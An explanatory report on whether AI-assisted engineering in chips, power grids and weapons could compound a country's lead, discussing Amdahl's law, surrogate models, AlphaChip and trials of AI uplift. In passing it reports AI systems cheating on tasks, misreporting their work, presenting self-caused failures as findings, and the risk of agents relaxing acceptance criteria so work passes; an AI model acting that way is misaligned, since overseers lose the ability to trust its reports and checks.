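# AI-accelerated research in chips, power grids and weapons as a source of national advantage

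## The argument and the background it needs

Engineers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to design computer chips, plan electricity grids and develop weapons. Some governments, companies and analysts see this as a source of national power. They argue that a country with better AI will improve these technologies faster than its rivals. They expect better chips and more electricity to improve the country's AI in turn, so that its lead grows each time this cycle repeats. American officials and AI companies made versions of this argument in 2025 and 2026, and at least one American analyst has described a similar process in China.

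The argument is a chain of four claims:

1. AI speeds up engineering research.
2. The speed-up is large in chips, electricity grids and weapons.
3. Progress in those sectors improves AI in turn, or adds to the country's resources.
4. A country that starts ahead therefore pulls further ahead.

Each claim in this list can be true even if the next one is false, so evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others. AI might halve the time it takes to plan a power line without shortening the years it takes to get permission to build it. It might produce much better missiles, which do not help anyone train a better model. Chips and AI might improve each other for decades without any country gaining on another, because rivals do the same or buy the results. A country can also pull ahead in chips without help from AI, by outspending everyone else.

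### Cycles, loops and leads

A development cycle is the full sequence of design, checking, building, testing and approval that turns a requirement into a working, accepted product. Impressively short development times often cover only part of this sequence. OpenAI (2026) reported a development time of nine months for Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models that it designed with the chipmaker Broadcom. That figure covers the period from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, but excludes the manufacture, testing and installation in data centres that follow.

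Much of the hope for shorter cycles rests on AI agents. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House's economists, describes agentic AI as systems that go beyond producing content and "execute actions in order to accomplish goals". In engineering, where a chatbot can suggest a change to a circuit, an agent can make the change itself, run the simulator, read the errors and try again.

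In a feedback loop, an improvement makes further improvements of the same kind easier or cheaper. These loops vary in strength, and many real ones are weak.

A lead is the number of years a follower needs, at its own pace, to reach the leader's current position. Suppose one country is two years ahead of another in chip design. If both improve at the same pace, the lead will still be two years a decade from now. If the leader improves 1.5 times as fast, then after four years it has added six years of progress, measured at the follower's pace, while the follower has added four, so the lead has grown from two years to four. The leader's faster pace may have nothing to do with being ahead and may just come from having more engineers.

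A compounding advantage is a lead that grows because being ahead speeds up the leader's progress. Suppose each year of lead adds a tenth to the leader's pace. A two-year lead then becomes 2.2 years after one year and 2.42 after two, and it doubles in a little over seven. The fourth claim requires a compounding advantage, which is a much stronger condition than a lasting lead.

A feedback loop alone does not lengthen a country's lead. If the follower gets the same tools two years late and uses them equally well, both countries speed up, and the follower still passes each milestone two years after the leader. But more progress happens in those two years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that very rapid AI progress could let a state turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance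 in cyberspace. A lead of the same length could therefore matter far more.

### Why chips, grids and weapons

Of the three fields, chips are the most directly tied to AI. Developers train and run their models on chips, so a chip that does more work for each watt or dollar lets its owner train and run more AI. AI can also help design chips, so progress in each can speed up the other. This feedback is slow, though. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

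Electricity helps AI less directly than chips do, because a better grid helps by letting a country run more chips. *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a student essay in the Hamiltonian Journal, reports that a processor in a modern AI cluster draws 700 to 1,200 watts, against 150 to 200 for the main processor in an ordinary server, and that the wait for a grid connection is up to seven years in some places. But extra power helps AI only where data centres are short of power. A country that is short of chips will get more from using its new electricity in factories and homes, which is why the third claim has to mention national resources as well as AI.

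Weapons are mainly an end use of AI. A better drone does not make the next model more capable, and most of what a country gains from faster weapons research stays in its armed forces. Military work can improve AI modestly in one way, by supplying data. In its January 2026 AI strategy memo, the US defence department (now called the Department of War) counts operational data from two decades of military and intelligence work among America's advantages, and believes no other military can replicate it (Department of War, 2026). Such data would mostly improve military systems.

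Weapons, by contrast, belong in the argument because they are a large part of why anyone worries about the lead. They also make it risky to add the three sectors together, because a country that develops chips 20 per cent faster may partly get that gain back as better AI, while the same speed-up in weapons development gives it better weapons.

### From Good's machine to national strategy

The British statistician I. J. Good published the central idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Good imagined that engineers would start with a machine whose potential intelligence was no greater than a small lizard's. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times more, and one to match the baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The result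 would be "an explosive development in science", by which Good meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen. Good guessed that the date would be 1978.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He expected people to build only the first such machine, and machines to design all the later ones. The argument appears in the paper's best-known passage, which History of Information reproduces in *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

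In the 1962 essay, Good wanted a single machine under United Nations control, not a way for one country to beat another. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would confer, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together.

The word "unquestionably" was too strong. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) compares machine design to chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements in play. Suppose intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm. After time T, it will have grown roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line, so the machine keeps improving itself without an intelligence explosion. The post's author thinks this pattern is very plausible for machine design but doesn't claim to know.

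Engineers have worked in a similar loop for decades. Faster computers run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design faster computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the writer doubted that progress in chips would slow to a crawl if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, and so doubted that the loop was strong. A reader objected that chips had become too complex to design without a computer, and that engineers must simulate a design before they make it. Both may be right, because a tool can be indispensable without making each year's progress faster than the last.

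Between 1971 and 2011, the computing power of a chip rose about a million times while investment in semiconductors rose 18 times, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an explainer from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Progress was fairly steady, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years as investment kept growing. Chan and colleagues accept that past technologies had feedback loops, and give chips as their example. They think AI may differ in how much of the work it could do. Design software took over only some of an engineer's tasks, but AI could take over a growing share, so that each improvement speeds up more of the research than the one before.

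Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, stated the national version of the argument clearly in January 2025. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* defended American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. He argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while. Because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

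Amodei called this a possibility and said it was unclear whether such a world would last. "Durable" could also mean either that the lead grows or only that it survives. Amodei did not think AI alone would decide which country led. Even if the two countries had equally good AI, China's industrial base and its capacity to direct talent and money to military uses might give it a commanding lead.

By the end of 2025, American officials were using similar language. In December, Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, testified to Congress about the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with AI. Gil (2025) promised to connect AI to laboratory equipment in closed loops, "getting better and faster with each loop", and to innovate faster than America's adversaries. He gave no measurement of how much faster each loop gets.

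A month later the Department of War applied the same thinking to weapons. In a memo, it told commanders that "speed wins" and that they must manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables. One project is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The department also told commanders to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. People who believe this argument have a reason to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

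The Council of Economic Advisers was more careful. Its paper considers whether AI will bring a second "Great Divergence", the first being the period when industrialising nations pulled away from the rest of the world. The forecasts it collects for AI's eventual contribution to economic output range from about 1 per cent to more than 45 per cent, which is too wide a range to settle the question.

Companies also describe loops of their own. In OpenAI's "flywheel", better infrastructure makes computing more efficient, which supports better models and then better products, and the revenue pays for the next generation of infrastructure. This loop depends on sales as much as on research, and it is a single company's. It would become a national advantage only if the gains stayed in the country, but OpenAI hopes that AI-assisted chip design will lower the cost of computing across the whole industry.

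Anthropic returned to the subject in May 2026 with *2028*, which warns that AI could soon alter the balance of power among nations and urges the United States and its allies to stay ahead. In the paper's favourable outcome, as summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, America locks in its lead in computing power. That outcome depends heavily on export controls, and a lead that one country protects by holding another back can last for years without compounding. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, likens the company's confidence to religious dogma and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence.

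China has such loops too. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes two. In the digital loop, Chinese laboratories publish their models for anyone to download, and wide use leads to quick improvement, which attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the physical loop, cheap models go into factories, logistics networks and robots, which generate data that developers can use to improve the models.

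Luong argues that American export controls mainly affect the digital loop and are poorly suited to the physical one. Luong says only that the industrial data "may compound", which fairly describes the evidence. Still, if both countries have loops, the fourth claim requires the leader's loop to run faster than the follower's, not just evidence that the American loop works.

### What AI can do in engineering in December 2026

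AI systems are now very good at engineering that they can do and test entirely on a computer. They write most of the code at the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

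In hardware, OpenAI used its own models to speed up parts of the design of Jalapeño. It also credits Broadcom's expertise and close work between its software and hardware teams, and does not say how much time each saved. The systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Most of these results come from software, where an agent can try a change and quickly see whether it worked, whereas engineers must still build and fire a new missile motor to find out whether it works.

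## How AI shortens a development cycle, and what limits the gain

AI can shorten a development cycle by speeding up steps or reducing how often engineers have to repeat them. It helps much more with design and checking, which happen on computers, than with building, testing and approval.

### Requirements and candidate designs

Suppose engineers are designing a metal plate that cools a computer processor with water. The requirements might be that the plate keeps the processor below 80°C, weighs under 400 grams and costs less than $30. A language model can draft these requirements and look for gaps in them. That saves little time, but mistakes at this stage are expensive to fix later, and AI can also hide them. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from circuit design. An instruction to "preserve throughput" could refer to the steady rate, to the average rate when data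 arrive in bursts, or to a limit on delay. An AI assistant may pick the wrong meaning, build the circuit to match, and then write tests based on the same meaning, so the faulty circuit passes every test.

Engineers then need designs to choose from. If the plate has ten dimensions and each can take ten values, there are ten billion possible plates, far too many to simulate. AI can help decide which ones to try.

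Bayesian optimisation suits cases where each trial is expensive. Engineers fit a statistical model to the designs they have tried. For every untried design x, the model gives a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). A common rule is to try the design with the highest μ(x) + κσ(x), where κ is a number the engineers choose. Raising κ shifts the choice from designs that already look good towards designs about which little is known. The engineers add each result to the model before they choose again.

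Reinforcement learning suits designs that a program can build through a series of choices, such as where to put each part. The program gets a score for the finished design, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that choices that led to high scores become more likely. Training can take many thousands of attempts, so the method is practical only where scoring a design takes little time and computing power.

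### Simulation and surrogate models

Scoring is often slow, because an accurate simulation of heat, airflow or stress can take hours. A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation of such a simulation. To make one, engineers run the slow simulator on a range of designs and record each design x with the simulator's output y. They then adjust the parameters of a neural network f to minimize the total squared error, Σ(f(x) − y)². They hold back some examples to check the network's predictions.

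Suppose that one simulation of the cooling plate takes 10 hours of computer time and that engineers run 2,000 simulations to train the surrogate, which takes 20,000 hours. If the surrogate scores a design in a thousandth of a second, it can screen a million designs in about 17 minutes. The engineers then run the best 50 through the slow simulator, which takes another 500 hours. Without the surrogate, the same computer time would have covered only 2,050 designs. The surrogate therefore lets the engineers search about 500 times as many designs, though it saves no computer time on this plate. It would save time on the next plate if that plate is similar enough.

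Surrogates fail outside their training data because training constrains the network's predictions only near the examples. Suppose all the training plates had water channels 1 to 3 millimetres wide, and narrower channels always cooled better. The network will probably continue the trend and predict excellent cooling for a channel 0.3 millimetres wide. In a real plate, the pump might be unable to push enough water through, and the processor would overheat. Automated search makes this worse. It looks for the designs with the best predicted scores, and some of those scores are high only because the surrogate is wrong.

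Wang points out that a surrogate can be accurate on average and still make its worst errors close to the limits that a design must respect. Engineers often want designs close to those limits, since a plate far cooler than it needs to be is probably too heavy or too expensive. Wang recommends using a more accurate simulation for designs that are near a limit or outside the range in which engineers have checked the surrogate, and never letting a surrogate replace a mandatory final check.

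In *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year research plan for AI and computer hardware, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) put some hope in models that combine learning with known physics. One way to build such a model is to penalise a network during training when its predictions break a physical law, such as the conservation of energy. The network then usually needs fewer examples. Chen and colleagues also say a shortage of shared data and benchmarks is holding this work back.

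Surrogates should therefore help most with variations on existing products. Drug research shows a somewhat similar pattern. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites studies in which AI sped up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and for companies with enough expertise to discard false positives.

AI agents also save the time engineers spend operating their software, which agents can increasingly do through the same screens people use. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. An agent can try many simulations overnight, but someone still needs to check its work if it fails more than a quarter of its tasks.

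### Verification, prototypes, tests and approval

In verification, engineers check that a design meets its requirements before they pay to build it. AI can write tests, run them and trace the cause of a failure. But the tests are much less useful if the same system wrote the design. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, report many cases in which AI generated both, despite the long-standing practice of keeping the two jobs separate. They consider this more dangerous in chips than in software, because a company can't easily repair a faulty chip the way it can update a faulty program. Using a second AI system as a judge may not help much, since it may have learned from the same data and share the same mistaken assumption.

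Human reviewers may not be very independent either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 data analysts to study a policy with the help of an AI agent. At each of four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent when they later explained their decisions. Reviewers who agree with an agent this often add little judgement of their own, even when their choices are defensible, as they were here.

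AI does less to speed up the building of each prototype, because someone still has to make it. It saves time mainly by reducing the number of prototypes needed. If a model ranks the candidates well, engineers can build the best three instead of the best twenty.

Automated laboratories speed up physical testing. Robots prepare the samples, instruments measure them, and a program uses the results to choose the next experiment, so the laboratory can run all night without waiting for staff. But a sample that needs 12 hours in a furnace still takes 12 hours. More furnaces would allow more experiments at once without making any single one faster.

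Approval is up to a customer, a regulator or a military command. AI can assemble the evidence and draft the application, and officials can use it to read applications faster. It can't do much to shorten a legally required consultation period, and if applications become easy to write, officials may receive more of them.

### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a program that engineers cannot speed up limits how fast the whole program can run. The same arithmetic, now called Amdahl's law, applies to a development cycle. If a fraction f of the total time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the total speed-up is

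S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Wang gives the example of a development cycle in which producing designs takes a fifth of the time. If an AI system produces designs 20 times faster, the whole cycle becomes only 1.235 times faster. Even if designs took no time, the cycle would be 1.25 times faster.

When steps speed up by different amounts, each step's new time, as a fraction of the original total, is its original share divided by its speed-up. The total speed-up is 1 divided by the sum of these fractions. The table applies this to an invented 24-month project. In the middle column, AI makes design three times faster and verification twice as fast. In the last column, both are instant.

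| Step | Without AI (months) | With AI (months) | Instant design and verification (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Verification | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fabrication | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Testing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

With AI, the project takes 15 months, 1.6 times faster than before. Fabrication and testing used to take 38 per cent of the time and now take 60 per cent, so they have become the bottleneck. Doubling the speed of design and verification again would save three more months, and so would doubling the speed of fabrication alone.

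The speedup also depends on where the cycle ends. In one of Wang's invented scenarios, a reusable piece of digital design reaches acceptance 1.83 times faster. With the same improvement at each step, development of a complete chip is only 1.47 times faster, because the chip also has to be manufactured and go through further tests.

Amdahl's law can overstate or understate the gain because it assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a design would have waited a month for a test machine anyway, finishing it a month earlier does not shorten the cycle.

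Amdahl's law also assumes that extra work at one step can't replace work at another. Economists often allow some replacement. Bazzichi and colleagues model research effort as a geometric average over many tasks. If α is the automation share and AI becomes m times as productive, total effort rises by a factor of m to the power α. With α at 0.2 and m at 20, that factor is 1.82, well above the 1.235 from Amdahl's law, and it has no upper limit as m grows. I think the amount of replacement possible differs from step to step. Extra simulation can replace some physical tests, but extra design work can't replace the weeks a product spends in a factory.

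Amdahl's law leaves out failed attempts too. Suppose the prototype in the 24-month project has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and a failure adds nine months of fabrication and testing. If the second prototype always works, the expected length is 28.5 months. Better verification that cut the chance of failure to 20 per cent would reduce the expected length to 25.8 months without making any step faster. Such savings could be large in chips, where only 14 per cent of projects had working silicon at the first attempt, according to a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites. Wang does not claim that today's agents reduce such failures.

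### The time to an accepted change

Companies that sell AI design tools usually report how much faster a particular task has become. Wang proposes measuring the time to an accepted change instead. The clock starts when engineers have both a request for a change and the conditions for accepting it, and stops when the change meets all the conditions, including any human approvals. The AI system that proposes the change must not be able to alter the conditions, or it could "fix" a slow circuit by lowering the required speed. Attempts that never succeed must stay in the statistics, because averaging only the successes would make a careless process look fast.

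This measure can get worse as AI gets faster. Suppose a full check of one candidate takes eight hours and a company has ten machines for it, so it can check 30 candidates a day. There was no queue when engineers produced five a day, but if an agent produces 100, the queue grows by 70 a day and good designs wait behind bad ones. The company then has to filter out more than 70 per cent of the candidates with faster checks, which may also reject some unusual designs that would have worked. Wang warns that the number of accepted changes can fall while the number of proposed ones rises.

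The time saved also depends heavily on how many earlier checks a change invalidates. Wang illustrates this with an invented cycle of 100 units of time: 20 for producing the design, 10 for coordination and review, and 70 for verification. Producing the design 20 times faster cuts the total to 81. If engineers can also show that three-quarters of the earlier checks still hold, and keeping the records needed for this takes 4 units, the total drops to 32.5. But if the change affects the whole design, they have to repeat every check as well as keep the records, which brings the total to 85. Even a one-line change can affect the whole design, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much must be rechecked.

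Wang accepts that better models may also speed up major parts of verification, which would shrink the queue. The argument is entirely theoretical. Wang measured no real projects and reports that there is no comparable public record of accepted changes over time.

### What trials have measured

Most controlled trials of AI assistance cover programming and desk research. These should be favourable cases, because nobody has to build anything.

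METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran two trials with experienced open-source programmers (METR 2026). In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, but tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

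The second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time by 18 per cent for people who had taken part before and by 4 per cent for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said that they had not submitted some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

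METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gets around this problem by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight working hours to speed up a script that trains an AI model, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot, and it compared two AI models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. But it suggests that trials of 2025 models are a poor guide to models from late 2026.

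People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in spring 2026, the median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) warns that the true figure may be lower. METR asked about value and speed separately. The two can differ because people often use AI for extra jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and those jobs may not be worth much.

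Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports the trial that comes closest to measuring a whole research cycle. In March 2026 the company recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, selected at random, access to its own agent, Claude Code. They were more likely than the control group to use AI for cleaning data (34 per cent against 25), for analysis (42 against 35) and for checking whether results held up (39 against 28). After six months they had started 14 per cent more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers.

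Social science papers often take more than six months, so the extra projects may still lead to extra papers. Many people in the control group also used AI, which narrows the difference between the groups. Even so, the result is what one would expect if AI speeds up the analysis but other steps delay the paper.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Of those who answered a survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. These respondents had all signed up for ChatGPT, and the survey measured their optimism rather than actual discoveries.

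Comparisons without random assignment give much larger effects. Bazzichi and colleagues cite an analysis of papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63 per cent. But scientists who were already productive may be quicker to take up new tools. Anthropic found that social scientists who chose to use coding agents produced more research than those who did not, but giving out access at random did not increase the number of papers.

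One famous result deserves no weight. In late 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper claimed that a large company had given an AI tool to more than 1,000 of its scientists in random order, and that with it they discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. It looked like the best evidence available on AI in industrial research, and leading economists praised it. In May 2025, after an internal review that it did not publish, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the findings, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Because the data may not be real, the 44 per cent figure is not usable even as a rough guide or an upper limit.

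Other researchers test whether AI can do a whole piece of work alone. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65 per cent of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

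Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. The models can still meet it on simple work. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that job.

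AI scores lower on tests that include engineering, though its scores are improving fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects, including computer-aided design and architecture. When the test first came out, the best agent produced work as good as a professional's on 2.5 per cent of projects, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a best score of 12 per cent on a harder test that includes chip design, hardware design and materials science.

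The strongest evidence of a faster research organisation comes from AI development itself. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their findings: the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. AI research is also mostly software work, so the same tools should bring smaller gains in sectors that have to build physical things.

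### What makes a sector responsive

Five properties make a sector more likely to speed up a lot:

- **A clear measure of success.** Search methods need a score to improve. In Epoch's tests, models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement.
- **Accurate simulation.** Engineers can then reject bad designs before they build anything. Where the simulation is wrong, a faster search only finds its errors sooner.
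- **Cheap and quick physical tests.** These correct the simulations and supply new training data. An engineer who can run a test every day learns far more in a year than one who gets a single flight test.
- **Ample data.** Lee and colleagues contrast the billions of lines of public software code with chip designs, which companies keep behind confidentiality agreements and tie to particular manufacturing processes. AI can sometimes fill such a gap. Bazzichi and colleagues cite evidence that after the release of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown.
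- **Light approval.** A software company can often release a change on the day it is ready. Where a mistake could black out a city or kill a soldier, approval takes longer for good reasons, and cutting it short may only move the delay to after an accident.

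## Chip design

Chip design suits AI partly because engineers can score a digital circuit by its speed, power use and size, and can simulate it accurately before a factory makes it. But a serious mistake that survives until manufacture can delay a chip by months and require an expensive new set of masks, the plates that carry the circuit's pattern, so engineers spend much of a project checking their work. AI has made some design steps much faster, but there is less evidence that whole chips arrive much sooner.

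### From architecture to tape-out

A chip project starts with the architecture, the overall plan for what the chip will do and which blocks it will contain. For an AI chip, engineers choose how many multipliers to include, how much memory to put beside them and how data will move between them. AI agents can write simulators for competing plans and run likely workloads on them. People still make the main choices, which depend partly on guesses about what customers will want in three years.

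Engineers then describe each block in a language such as SystemVerilog. This register-transfer level (RTL) code specifies which values the chip stores in its registers at each tick of its clock and what it calculates between ticks. A synthesis tool turns the code into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that the factory can produce. The tool can simplify the logic between registers, but its ability to move the registers is much more limited. A language model can rewrite the code to change the logic and move the registers.

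*OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, gives the example of a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of numbers and adds up the results. If the circuit adds the products one after another, the last addition has to wait for the 14 before it. If it adds them in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, it still does 15 additions but needs only four rounds. The designer also has to decide where to put the registers. Removing a row of them saves area and power, but signals then have to pass through more logic in each clock cycle, and the whole block may need a slower clock.

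In practice, verification runs alongside the coding. Engineers simulate the circuit on chosen inputs, which shows only how it behaves on those inputs. They also use formal tools to try to prove that a property holds for every allowed input. AI can write tests and suggest properties to prove.

Rewritten circuits are hard to verify because their outputs must arrive at the right time as well as be correct. For example, if an AI model removes a register from a block that passes results to a neighbour, the block may still pass ordinary tests. But if the neighbour pauses while new data keep coming in, the block overwrites a result that the missing register would have held. To rule this out, engineers can start the old and new circuits from the same reset state and try to prove that both give acceptable outputs for every permitted sequence of inputs. On a large block, the proof tool may run out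 of time before establishing whether they do.

This arrangement suits language models. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten is still useful if a reliable tool rejects the wrong answers using little time or computing power. However, the tool won't catch a mistake in the requirements themselves.

In physical layout, software places millions of standard cells and larger blocks, such as memories, on the chip and routes wires between them. Some savings from the earlier stages disappear here. For example, if two distant parts of a chip share one adder, the design needs fewer cells but longer wires, and it may be slower. Engineers have to recheck the timing at different temperatures and voltages. AI can place blocks and tune the hundreds of settings in layout software. Synopsys, one of the main suppliers of chip-design software, has sold a tuning tool, DSO.ai, since 2020.

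At tape-out, AI can help prepare the final checks, but managers have to decide whether the evidence justifies paying for manufacture. AI becomes useful again months later, during bring-up, when the first chips come back from the factory and engineers have to test them and write software for them.

### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known and most disputed attempt to automate part of physical layout. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described it in the 2021 *Nature* paper *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. The system places macros, which are large components such as blocks of memory. A poor arrangement lengthens wires across the chip. Engineers had usually arranged macros by hand, over weeks or months.

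AlphaChip treats placement as a game. It divides the chip into a grid and puts down one macro at a time, starting with the largest. At each turn a neural network takes in the list of connections between components and the positions of the macros already on the grid, and gives every free square a probability. Once all the macros are down, a conventional program places the standard cells in clusters, treating the wires between them like springs. The finished arrangement then gets a score:

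R = −(W + λC + γD).

W is the estimated length of wire, C is congestion (too many wires competing for the same space) and D is how tightly the components are packed. The constants λ and γ set how much C and D count. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to raise this score. The score is a quick estimate, because a full layout of each attempt would take hours. Google first trained the network on 20 blocks from its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), so that it would need less training on a new block.

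Google reported that the system took under six hours to produce arrangements as good as or better than those of its engineers in power, performance and area. Google used some of these arrangements in its next TPU.

Critics doubted that the system was better than older methods. *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, a 2022 paper by Satrajit Chatterjee, then at Google, and several co-authors, reported that simulated annealing produced better results with less computing power. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes and keeps mostly the good ones. Google declined to publish the paper, saying it did not meet the company's standards.

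Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, had welcomed the *Nature* paper in a commentary in the same issue. His group then tried to reproduce the paper's results and rebuilt the parts Google had not released. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues found that simulated annealing and a commercial tool from Cadence usually did better on their test circuits. They also found that Google's code used starting positions from a commercial layout tool, which the *Nature* paper had not made clear, and that the quick score poorly predicted the final layout's quality. Kahng retracted his commentary that year.

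Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, went further in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), arguing that the *Nature* paper had left out important steps and most of the data needed to repeat the work, and that Google's method was slower and worse than the alternatives.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had skipped the training on earlier blocks that the method depends on, used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested the system on circuits for older manufacturing processes. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The objection about training is a good one, since a system that learns from experience will do worse without it. Outsiders could have trained a network with the published code, but Google did not release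 its own trained network until September 2024, more than a year after the San Diego study.

*Nature* warned readers in 2023 that it was looking into the paper's claims. It closed the matter in September 2024 with an addendum from Google and did not retract the paper. Google reported at the same time that AlphaChip had placed 25 blocks in its Trillium TPU, with wires 6.2 per cent shorter than in its engineers' versions. Google probably would not keep using a tool that made its chips worse, but the public evidence leans against the claim that reinforcement learning places macros better than the best conventional software. Google's circuits are secret, so outsiders cannot settle this question on the designs that matter most. Even by Google's account, AlphaChip speeds up only one step in one stage of chip design, and a 6 per cent saving in wire is useful but does not amount to a new generation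 of chip.

### How long Jalapeño took

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is a more ambitious case, because the company credits AI with helping to shorten the whole project. Jalapeño is an inference chip, which runs trained AI models. When OpenAI and Broadcom announced it in June 2026, they said they believed its nine months to tape-out, when the finished design is sent for manufacture, were the fastest such development ever for an advanced chip. The announcement also said the nine months ran "from design to production", which is wrong if production means making chips for use.

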